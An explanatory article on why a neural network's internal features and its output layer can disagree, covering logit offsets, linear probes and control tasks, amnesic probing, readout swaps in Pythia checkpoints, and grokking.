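# Feature-output discrepancies in neural networks: why internal representations and output layers can disagree about what was learned

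## What does it mean for a network's features and its output layer to disagree?

Nearly all the layers of a neural network classifier turn an input, such as a photograph or text, into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, the output layer, turns those features into a score for every possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Sometimes the features still separate cats from dogs, but the network answers "dog" for both. This mismatch is called a feature-output discrepancy. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, describe it as a persistent paradox of continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks. It also occurs in language models and in classifiers trained on biased data. A wrong answer alone does not show which stage failed, and the remedy depends on which one did.

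### The parts of a classifier

Write the classifier as

f(x) = W φ(x) + b.

Here x is the input and φ, the feature map, stands for every layer before the last. The vector φ(x) contains the features of x, which many papers call the representation or hidden state. The output layer consists of a matrix W, with one row w_c for each class c, and a vector b, with one constant b_c for each class. The score for class c, called its logit, is w_c·φ(x) + b_c, and the prediction is the class with the highest logit. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) splits networks at the same place, because simple feed-forward networks, image models and transformers, the architecture behind language models, commonly have a final linear layer.

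The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k).

If every logit goes up by the same constant, the constant cancels in the softmax and no probability changes. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits. For two classes A and B with logits f_A and f_B, the odds of A against B are exp(f_A − f_B).

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class, by adjusting W, b and the parameters inside φ together. For each training input x, a small step adds a multiple of φ(x), proportional to 1 − p_y, to the correct class's row of W, and subtracts a multiple proportional to p_c from the row of each other class c. This moves the correct row towards the features and the other rows away from them. The loss also pushes the features towards the correct row. Training therefore directly fits rows and features to each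 other only on the inputs it includes. Fine-tuning continues this process from the W, b and φ of an already trained network, using new data, often a much smaller set.

A language model ends in the same kind of layer. Its features are the hidden state h it computes from the text so far, and its classes are tokens, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. The output layer, called the unembedding, has one row per token. Multiplying it by h gives a logit for every token, and softmax converts these logits into the probability that each token comes next.

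### Available and expressed

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between available and expressed information. Information is available if a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features, can read it from them. It is expressed if the network's own output layer scores the right answer above the wrong one. In the paper's example, the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". The subject's number is available if a probe can tell plural prompts from singular ones by their hidden states. It is expressed if "are" gets a higher logit than "is", which depends on a single direction in the hidden state, the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output layer's weight matrix. Hidden states can separate singular from plural along a direction orthogonal to that one, in which case the information is available but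 has no effect on the choice between "is" and "are".

The feature-output gap measures this disagreement as the accuracy of a linear probe, a new classifier trained on the frozen features, minus the accuracy of the network's own output. The output layer is itself a linear classifier on those features, so the best possible probe is at least as accurate. A gap clearly below zero suggests a poor probe or too few examples to train it.

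### A network with two classes

Let every input of class A have features (2, 0) and every input of class B have features (0, 2). Let the output rows be w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0, 1), with b = 0. An input of class A then scores 2 for A and 0 for B, and an input of class B scores 0 for A and 2 for B. Softmax turns a lead of 2 into a probability of about 0.88, and the network classifies every input correctly.

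If a badly set b adds 3 to A's logit, inputs of class B score 3 for A and 2 for B, and the network labels them A with a probability of 0.73. The features haven't changed. This is a logit offset, and it multiplies the odds of A by e³, about 20, for every input. The logits still distinguish the classes, since A leads by 5 on inputs of class A and by only 1 on inputs of class B. The network's decision threshold is wrong, and subtracting 3 from A's logit corrects it.

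A network can also go wrong when the classes differ only in a feature to which the output layer gives zero weight. Suppose the example has a third feature, so that class A has features (2, 0, 1), class B has (2, 0, −1), and the output layer's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Inputs from both classes score 2 for A and 0 for B, so the network labels them all A. Adding a constant to either logit cannot separate the classes, because their logits are identical. A new classifier that gives weight to the third feature can. With rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −2), for instance, class A inputs score 4 for A and −2 for B, and class B inputs score 0 for A and 2 for B.

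Output layers commonly ignore some directions in feature space. An output layer for ten classes over 512 features leaves at least 502 independent directions in which the features can move without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, splits each feature vector into a part that the logits depend on and a part that has no effect on classification. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes an "effective null space" in OpenAI's GPT-2, a set of directions along which the hidden state can move with almost no effect on any logit, even though the model's unembedding has 50,257 rows over only 768 features. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) uses "dark space" to mean the directions with the smallest 5% of the unembedding's singular values, the factors by which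 the matrix stretches or shrinks what it multiplies.

The third way to break the network is to move the features. If we return to two coordinates and add (3, 0) to every feature vector, class A sits at (5, 0) and class B at (3, 2). Under the old rows, inputs of class B again score 3 for A and 2 for B, so the network classifies them as A. But the classes are as far apart as before, in the same direction, so a new classifier separates them as easily as it did at the start.

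### Why a common shift acts as a logit offset

The shift by (3, 0) gives the same logits, number for number, as the offset of 3. That holds in general. Add one vector v to all feature vectors and leave the output layer alone:

W(φ(x) + v) + b = (W φ(x) + b) + W v.

The extra term w_c·v changes the logit of class c by the same amount for every input x. In the example, it is 3 for class A and 0 for class B. A shift of (3, 3) would have added 3 to both logits and left the predictions unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A common shift therefore alters predictions only to the extent that w_c·v differs between classes.

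Wang and colleagues use the equivalence in the opposite direction. They remove b, the constant added to the logits, by moving the origin of the feature space. This works for any b if the rows of W are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as classes. Image classifiers usually have many more features than classes. A language model has far more tokens than features, so although every shift of the features still corresponds to a pattern of offsets across the vocabulary, most patterns of offsets can't be reproduced by a shift.

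Engineers sometimes cause a common shift on purpose by steering a language model, which means adding a multiple α of a vector v to its hidden states to push its text towards a topic or tone. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the vector is added just before the output layer. In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that is exponential in α and the same in every context, and softmax then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

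The equivalence holds only if the shift applies to every input and acts directly on the vector that W multiplies. If the shift moves only some of the inputs, the rest keep their old logits, and one constant per class cannot correct both groups. If it happens in an earlier layer, or before the normalisation step that precedes the unembedding in many language models, it can change different inputs' logits by different amounts.

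Nor can anyone tell from the logits alone whether the features or the output layer moved. He and colleagues write the change in a token's logit between two points in training as

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw,

where h is the hidden state and w the token's row. The first term comes from the features, the second from the output layer and the last from both changing together. An observer of the logits gets only the sum.

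### When the features merge

In the cases so far, the features contained information about the class that a new output layer could use. Suppose instead that the earlier layers change until every input from either class has features (2, 0). Any output layer now gives both classes the same logits. On equal numbers of A and B, no classifier using these features can be right more than half the time. An output cannot contain more information about the class than the features it is computed from, a fact called the data processing inequality.

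| State of the network | Features of A | Features of B | Logits (A, B) on A's inputs | Logits (A, B) on B's inputs | Own accuracy | Fresh linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Logit offset of +3 for A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Classes differ on an unread coordinate | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 50% | 100% |
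| Common shift by (3, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, 2) | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Merged features | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 50% | 50% |

The merged network and the one with the unread coordinate produce the same logits on every input, so telling them apart requires examining their features. The table also shows that the gap means little without the fresh classifier's own accuracy. The gap is 50 percentage points in the three repairable networks, but it is zero in both the merged network and the intact one.

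Real classes are clouds of points, so two classes can merge partially. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure this by dividing the squared distance between the two class averages by the sum of the classes' variances. This ratio doesn't change when both classes shift by the same amount, and it falls to zero when their averages coincide.

A nonlinear rule can also separate classes that a linear output layer cannot. For example, half of class A could lie at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), with half of class B at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for A and −1 for B, but both classes have the average (0, 0). *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing chosen concepts from features, proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average feature vector.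 The main step of the proof is that, with a convex loss, replacing every point by its class average never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If the averages coincide, the classifier then gives every point the same output, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

The theorem concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. In this example, a line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three quarters of the inputs correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds a similar caveat about ranking, since a linear score can still carry some information about which of two inputs belongs to which class even when the averages are equal.

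### What a repair costs

Adding one constant per class corrects an offset or a common shift. Using a coordinate that the output layer ignores requires new weight rows, so the layer must be retrained on labelled examples, but for ten classes and 512 features it has only 5,130 parameters. If the features have merged, the earlier layers must relearn the distinction from data that contain it.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, make the same distinction in continual learning, between output forgetting and feature forgetting. If a layer still encodes a concept as cleanly as before but the later computation no longer decodes it correctly, realigning the two recovers the lost performance. Later layers cannot, however, restore an encoding that has itself degraded. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, ask whether an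 ability missing from a fine-tuned classifier is "forgotten" for good or only "buried". A buried ability is good news for someone who wants it back, but a problem for someone who tried to delete it, say because it is dangerous, since anyone with access to the weights may be able to recover it just as easily.

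## How do researchers measure what the features contain?

Researchers decode a network's features with a rule other than its current output layer to find out whether the features have merged or the output layer decodes them incorrectly. A linear probe learns this rule from labelled examples, while a nearest-class-mean classifier computes it from class averages. A readout swap uses the output layer from the same network at another point in training. For earlier layers of a language model, researchers use a lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state through the final output layer.

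### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the frozen network, records the features and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. Training a linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the probe cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The probe's score is its accuracy on held-out inputs. To measure a feature-output gap, the researcher also scores the network's own output on the same inputs.

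A linear probe measures how easily a linear rule can extract the class, not how much information the features contain. Later layers cannot add information about an image's class, yet Alain and Bengio found that probe error in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block of layers. The layers rearrange information already in the image. A nonlinear probe could do much of that rearranging itself, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible one recovers any property computable from the input. A linear probe on the last layer shows what a replacement output layer of the same form could do.

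A low probe score is weaker evidence than a high one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is. No linear rule can compute the colour from those two features, just as none could separate the four points whose class depended on the product of their coordinates.

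### The nearest-class-mean classifier

This classifier computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and assigns an input to the class with the closest average:

prediction = argmin_c ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖².

Expanding the square gives ‖φ(x)‖² − 2 μ_c·φ(x) + ‖μ_c‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the closest average belongs to the class with the highest value of μ_c·φ(x) − ½‖μ_c‖². This is a linear classifier whose weight rows are the class averages. It fits only these averages, so it needs few examples and is less able than a probe to memorise labels.

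A nearest-class-mean classifier can also miss a distinction that a linear probe would find. Suppose class A's features are (4, 3) and (−2, −3), equally often, and class B's are (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate and gets half the inputs wrong. A linear probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for every class A input and −1 for every class B input.

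The averages also help detect a common shift. If every feature vector moves by the same amount, the old averages may misclassify inputs, but recomputed averages classify them exactly as before. Recomputing the averages doesn't help if the classes have merged.

### Readout swaps

A readout swap takes the features from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training, and decodes them with the output layer of another. In the notation of He and colleagues, adapted to this one, the logits are

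f^(t,s)(x) = W^(s) φ^(t)(x),

where checkpoint t supplies the features and checkpoint s the output layer. With t fixed, any change in the logits comes from the output layer. Nobody has to train a new classifier, since both parts come from the network's ordinary training. If a later output layer gets the right answer from earlier features, those features already contained the information in linear form.

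A failed swap is harder to interpret, because training can rotate the features and the output rows together. This leaves every product w_c·φ(x) the same, but an output layer from before the rotation no longer fits features from after it. He and colleagues therefore repeat their swaps after rotating the borrowed layer to match the original one as closely as possible. In one test this lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 56.6%, so the success of the unrotated swap had depended on the borrowed layer's orientation. When they report the best of many output layers, they treat its score as an upper bound, because they choose the layer after seeing the results.

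### Lenses for intermediate layers

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state, h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ), so the states at all layers have the same number of coordinates. The logit lens makes use of this by skipping the remaining updates and sending an intermediate state straight to the output layer:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W · Norm(h_ℓ),

where Norm is the model's final normalisation step. It needs no training or labels, but it assumes that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this often fails. In the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens. Its average token probabilities diverged from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while those of the smallest and largest models they compared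 from the Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, diverged by only 0.0068 bits.

Their tuned lens first translates the state with a learned matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Researchers train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reproduce the model's final probabilities, not the true next tokens, so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the model's output doesn't reflect. This also limits what a lens can show about the feature-output gap. At the last layer it returns the network's own output, so it cannot reveal an answer that the last features contain and the output layer misses.

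In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) compared the logit lens with a small nonlinear network that learns to correct the hidden state before decoding. On prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the lens got at most 28% right at any layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, while the small network reached 100%. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answers nonlinearly. But Gemma completes only 60% of these prompts correctly, and the small network was trained on the right answers to 80% of them, so some of its success may come from facts it learned from those answers.

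### How much of the success belongs to the probe?

The same doubt applies to any probe, because its training labels may never have been used to train the output layer. A probe can do well even on random features. When Alain and Bengio inserted probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A natural control is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does equally well there, the features contain the information, but not because of training. A high probe score on an old task is therefore evidence of retention only if a network that never learned the task scores lower.

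A probe can also fit meaningless labels. With d features, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points are specially aligned, so 512 features are enough to fit random labels on 513 examples. Testing on held-out data reveals this if every example gets its own random label, because accuracy falls to chance, but not if the random labels follow a pattern that recurs in the test data.

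In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For their control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

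| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes tag parts of speech about equally well, but the large nonlinear one could have done so mostly by memorising words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

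Control tasks also have flaws. They always give a word the same tag, even a word such as "love" that can be a noun or a verb, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. Accuracy on random tags also depends on both the probe and how clearly the features identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Low selectivity therefore doesn't settle whether the information is missing from the features.

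Studies from 2026 tend to use controls that target the particular shortcut a probe might take. As controls, He and colleagues train probes on shuffled labels, on random numbers in place of features, on the words of the prompt alone, and on features from the network before training. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers outperform it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with random projections of the features and a classifier that sees only the text, but warns that such checks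 cannot exclude every correlation with wording or context.

### Decodable information that the network doesn't use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the features contain the information, not that the network needs it for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on the simplest of these networks still told past from present in new sentences 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% after the same amount of ordinary training. Much of this accuracy came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy dropped to about 61%, still above the 50% expected by chance, and again hardly differed between the two kinds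 of training.

Testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from the features and check whether the output changes. They train a linear probe to predict the property, project the features to remove the directions the probe relies on, and repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the modified features to the original output layer. Because any damage to the features could hurt performance, they also remove an equal number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they supply the property's correct labels as extra inputs and retrain the output layer to see whether performance recovers.

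They applied this to the last-layer features of BERT, a language model, in a setting where the input included the word it had to predict. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, while always guessing the most common label would score 59%. Removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample. BERT might also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last.

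The size of these effects depends heavily on the removal method. For grammatical relations between words, the original procedure removed up to 738 directions from features with only 768 coordinates. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the result gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, calculated from the class averages. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, against 94.0% when they removed the same number of random directions. LEACE, which also removes information more precisely, left accuracy at 86.8%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them accounts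 for a drop of roughly 7 to 15 percentage points, rather than the 85 seen with the original procedure.

Information can also remain decodable after the network has stopped using it. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a model as it evaluated nested true-or-false expressions. Linear probes could still read an intermediate result long after the model had computed it. They also measured, without training a probe, how few random dimensions are enough to separate the true cases from the false ones. By this measure, separation peaked just before the model wrote the result, then fell, and rose again when a later step required the result.

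### Why cosine similarity is a poor substitute

A method that takes less compute is to compare each input's features before and after training, u and v, by their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. This similarity can be high when the features no longer separate the classes, and low when they still do. Suppose class A has features (10, 1) and class B has (10, −1), and training moves both to (10, 0). The cosine between old and new features is 0.995, but the classes have merged. If training instead rotates all the features by 90 degrees, the cosine is 0, but a new probe can separate the classes as well as before.

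Cosine similarity gives most weight to large components, but the distinction between classes may lie in a small one. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), language models' hidden states kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 throughout fine-tuning. The similarity fell as low as 0.557 when the same states were encoded with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each state by a few active entries from a large dictionary. Neither number shows whether a probe for a given task would still work. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) compares the weight vectors of hidden neurons with the known correct ones and finds that predictions can be noticeably worse even at a cosine similarity of about 0.997.

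More elaborate similarity scores have a related limitation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that several popular ones amount to averages over many possible decoding tasks. These scores can therefore stay high even when accuracy on the task of interest falls sharply.

### What each claim requires

To claim that information is decodable from a network's features, a researcher needs a probe whose accuracy on held-out data is clearly higher than that of control probes. One control is trained on shuffled labels, and another is given only surface properties of the input. If the claim is that training produced the information, the probe also needs to be clearly more accurate than one trained on the features of an untrained network.

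Showing that a repaired output layer could use the information in the features takes more evidence than showing that the information is there. The new classifier must be linear, act on the last-layer features and choose among all the classes the network handles. If a probe distinguishes "is" from "are", that doesn't show that either word would score higher than 50,000 other tokens. The repair must also work with the labelled data that would be available in practice, and it must not change answers that were already correct.

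To show that the network uses the information, researchers must change it inside the features and observe the predicted change in the output. A matched random change must have less effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) treats passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient. Failing it means only that the researchers have not shown that the network uses the information along the pathway they tested.

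Whether a feature-output gap can be repaired depends on the second claim, not the third. In the earlier example where the classes differed only in a third coordinate, the network does not use that coordinate, but a new output layer could.

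## Does the output layer lag behind the features during training?

The output layer lags behind the features early in the training of language models, but in some other networks the features lag instead. Training adjusts both at once, but they can improve at different rates. If the features begin to separate two classes before the output layer adjusts to them, a probe trained on the features is more accurate than the network's own output. If the output layer fits the training examples before the features capture anything that generalizes, the network classifies those examples correctly but gets new ones wrong.

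### Splitting up a change in a logit

With h for the hidden state and w for a token's output row, subtracting the old logit from the new one leaves a feature term, an output-layer term and a joint term:

(h + Δh)·(w + Δw) − h·w = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

Replacing w with d, the row for "are" minus the row for "is", gives the change in the lead of "are" over "is".

The split depends on which checkpoints a researcher compares. Suppose one coordinate of h starts at 0 for every prompt, training moves it to 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and d's weight on it rises from 0 to 2. For a plural prompt, the lead of "are" grows by 2, and the joint term accounts for all of that growth. If the researcher adds a checkpoint after the hidden state has changed but before d has, the lead stays at 0 over the first interval, and the output-layer term accounts for the entire rise over the second.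 At that middle checkpoint, a probe could separate plural from singular subjects, but the model's output would not yet favor "are" for the plural ones.

### Language models in the first 1% of training

He and colleagues looked for such checkpoints in Pythia, a family of language models whose developer, EleutherAI, published 154 checkpoints of each model. Their simplest test used 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", with 20 nouns in the singular and plural. After 512 of 143,000 training steps, a probe on the hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model identified the subject's number 93% of the time. The model itself chose correctly between "are" and "is" 50% of the time, which is chance.

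| Model and task | Probe, before training | Probe, step 512 | Own output, step 512 | Best other output layer, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Own output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "are" or "is" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, other verbs ("The judge by the street appears") | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 100% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B, "are" or "is" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
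| Pythia-6.9B, reflexive pronouns such as "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 85% | 90% |

Probes that received only the words of the "are" or "is" prompts stayed near chance, so the wording alone doesn't explain these results. For reflexive pronouns, however, the probe and the model's own output improved at about the same time. On the first two tasks in the table, the model's own output had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested, so the probe's lead could have lasted almost 500 steps or far fewer.

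These figures alone don't show that the output layer lagged behind the features. He et al. also decoded the step-512 hidden states with the model's output layers from other checkpoints, including later ones, and none did better than chance. If the output layer had only been late, a later one should have worked. Either the features also had to change before any of these layers could express the subject's number, or training rotated both the features and the output layer between checkpoints.

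The evidence that the output layer lags is clearer on ordinary text. Using Pythia-1B, He and colleagues decoded hidden states from steps 256 and 512 with the output layer from step 1,000. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, this lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for the step-256 states and 0.15 nats for the step-512 states. A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms, so a drop of 1.50 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 4.5. From step 2,000 on, the hidden states did best with their own output layer or one from a neighbouring checkpoint.

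Most of that improvement came from languages that Pythia rarely met in training. English made up about 97% of its training data but 2.3% of the test tokens. On English, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 output layer raised the loss on step-256 states by 0.73 nats. Swapping may help more in rare languages because the output layer's row for a rare token gets few updates that move it towards the features. The experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of script or of how the model splits words into tokens.

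The output layer itself changed most around this time. He and colleagues approximated each token's row in that layer, at 32 checkpoints, as a combination of a few directions from a shared dictionary, then tracked six kinds of change, such as how far the directions rotated. In Pythia, these changes peaked together between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, and 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted gave the same window. The rows also became organised by meaning, and by step 1,000, probes on the rows of Pythia-160M could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from another developer, the changes peaked 1% to 3% of the way through training, but the peak was not clearly higher than chance would produce (p = 0.12).

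Pythia-1B's final output layer raised accuracy on the "are" or "is" prompts from 80.0% to 92.5% when applied to hidden states from step 1,000. But after rotation, its accuracy on those states fell to 56.6%, well below that of the step-1,000 output layer. The gain therefore doesn't show that the relative positions of the final layer's rows were better, and it isn't clear evidence of a lag. The results on ordinary text are stronger evidence, because the same rotation did not change which output layer worked best on the step-256 and step-512 states.

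### Changing only the output layer's learning rate

The timing of the output layer's changes doesn't show what caused them, because the window in Pythia includes step 1,430, when the learning rate reaches its maximum at the end of warmup. So He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million parameters from the same starting weights on the same 10 billion tokens, changing only the output layer's learning rate. In this experiment, the probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and they compared its prediction with the frequency class of the model's top choice.

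| Output layer's learning rate | Median peak of its dictionary directions | Loss at step 128, compared with normal | Feature-output gap closed by | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | step 128 | 0.88 nats higher | step 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Normal | step 64 | – | step 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Four times normal | step 32 | 1.20 nats lower | step 1,024 | 3.369 |

Raising the output layer's learning rate made the layer develop earlier and reduced the early gap. In the run with the lowest rate, decoding the step-256 hidden states with the step-512 output layer lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and the gain persisted after rotation. In the run with the highest rate, each checkpoint's own output layer decoded its hidden states best. Halving the warmup in a fourth run left the median peak at step 64, which suggests that the output layer's timing depends more on its learning rate than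 on the length of the warmup.

The experiment also affects how the earlier layers train, because the output rows determine the gradients that reach them. He and colleagues trained only one model at each setting. The output layer held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. They also stopped training while the learning rate was still near its maximum, so the final losses don't show how the models would compare after a full training run.

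Still, a difference of more than 2 nats at step 128 had shrunk to less than 0.04 by the end. Someone choosing between training methods at step 128 could have mistaken a faster-learning output layer for a better model. The same problem affects attempts to date when a model learns something, because the first checkpoint that gives right answers may be when the output layer caught up with features that formed earlier.

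### Grokking

Sometimes a network gets every training example right while doing no better than chance on new ones, and then, much later, suddenly learns to get the new ones right too. Researchers call this grokking. Chou and colleagues produced it with addition modulo 113, combining two rearrangements of five objects, and multiplying the numbers at three unknown positions in a list of 40 entries, each 1 or −1. They propose that the output layer quickly fits the training examples, while features that also work for new examples develop slowly.

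The study tracked the features by estimating their critical dimension, which is the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to keep the classes linearly separable about half the time. It falls as the classes become easier to separate. Before test accuracy began to rise, the critical dimension had already gone through 20% to 80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5% to 50% on test inputs. The features were therefore improving while test accuracy stayed flat. At the low end of the test range, though, nearly all of the improvement on test inputs came after accuracy began to rise.

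Steady improvement in the features can produce a sudden jump in accuracy, because a prediction becomes correct only when the right class's logit overtakes the highest wrong one. Suppose memorisation gives a wrong class a logit lead of 3 on new inputs, and better features raise the right class's logit by 0.01 each epoch (one pass through the training data). Accuracy then stays flat for 300 epochs and jumps soon after.

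The evidence about the output layer is less direct. Chou and colleagues use a measure called alignment, which reflects how fast a new output layer would start to learn from the current features. Take two equally common classes, A and B, with labels 1 and −1 and average features μ_A and μ_B. Let a new output row start at zero and minimise half the mean squared error. The first gradient step moves the row along ½(μ_A − μ_B), and the loss initially falls at a rate of

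¼‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

Alignment divides a quantity proportional to this by the overall size of the features' inner products, so rescaling the features doesn't affect it.

Before grokking, alignment was much higher on training inputs than on test inputs. The difference was typically largest after the network had learned the training examples but before test accuracy rose, and it shrank towards zero as grokking finished. Alignment depends only on features and labels, not on the output layer's weights, so a large difference means that the features themselves separated the classes better on training inputs. Some of the memorising therefore took place in the earlier layers. Chou and colleagues conclude instead that the output layer's updates favoured the training examples.

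The difference was much smaller in networks that Chou and colleagues trained to avoid grokking. However, in five of the six comparisons, those networks also had more training examples, which alone could have reduced the difference. Grokking also did not always occur; on the product task, the transformer grokked in only one of three runs.

They also re-examined a network that other researchers had made to grok on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by enlarging its initial weights and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Its test accuracy ended at around 80%. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, can reach nearly 98% on MNIST, although the comparison is fair only if it is also trained on just 1,000 images. Before the network grokked, probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the features worse. The gap between training and test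 accuracy was also larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the output layer was overfitting as well. Both problems disappeared with normal initial weights and 10,000 images, but because both conditions changed together, the test doesn't show which of them was responsible.

### The lazy-to-rich explanation

An earlier explanation puts the delay in the features alone. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network first fits its training data while its features barely change, and learns useful features only later. In the first phase, which they call lazy, the output with parameters θ stays close to a linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

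f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀).

Early in training, the gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) acts as a fixed set of features of the input x, and training only adjusts how much weight each feature gets. In the later "rich" phase, the features themselves adapt to the task.

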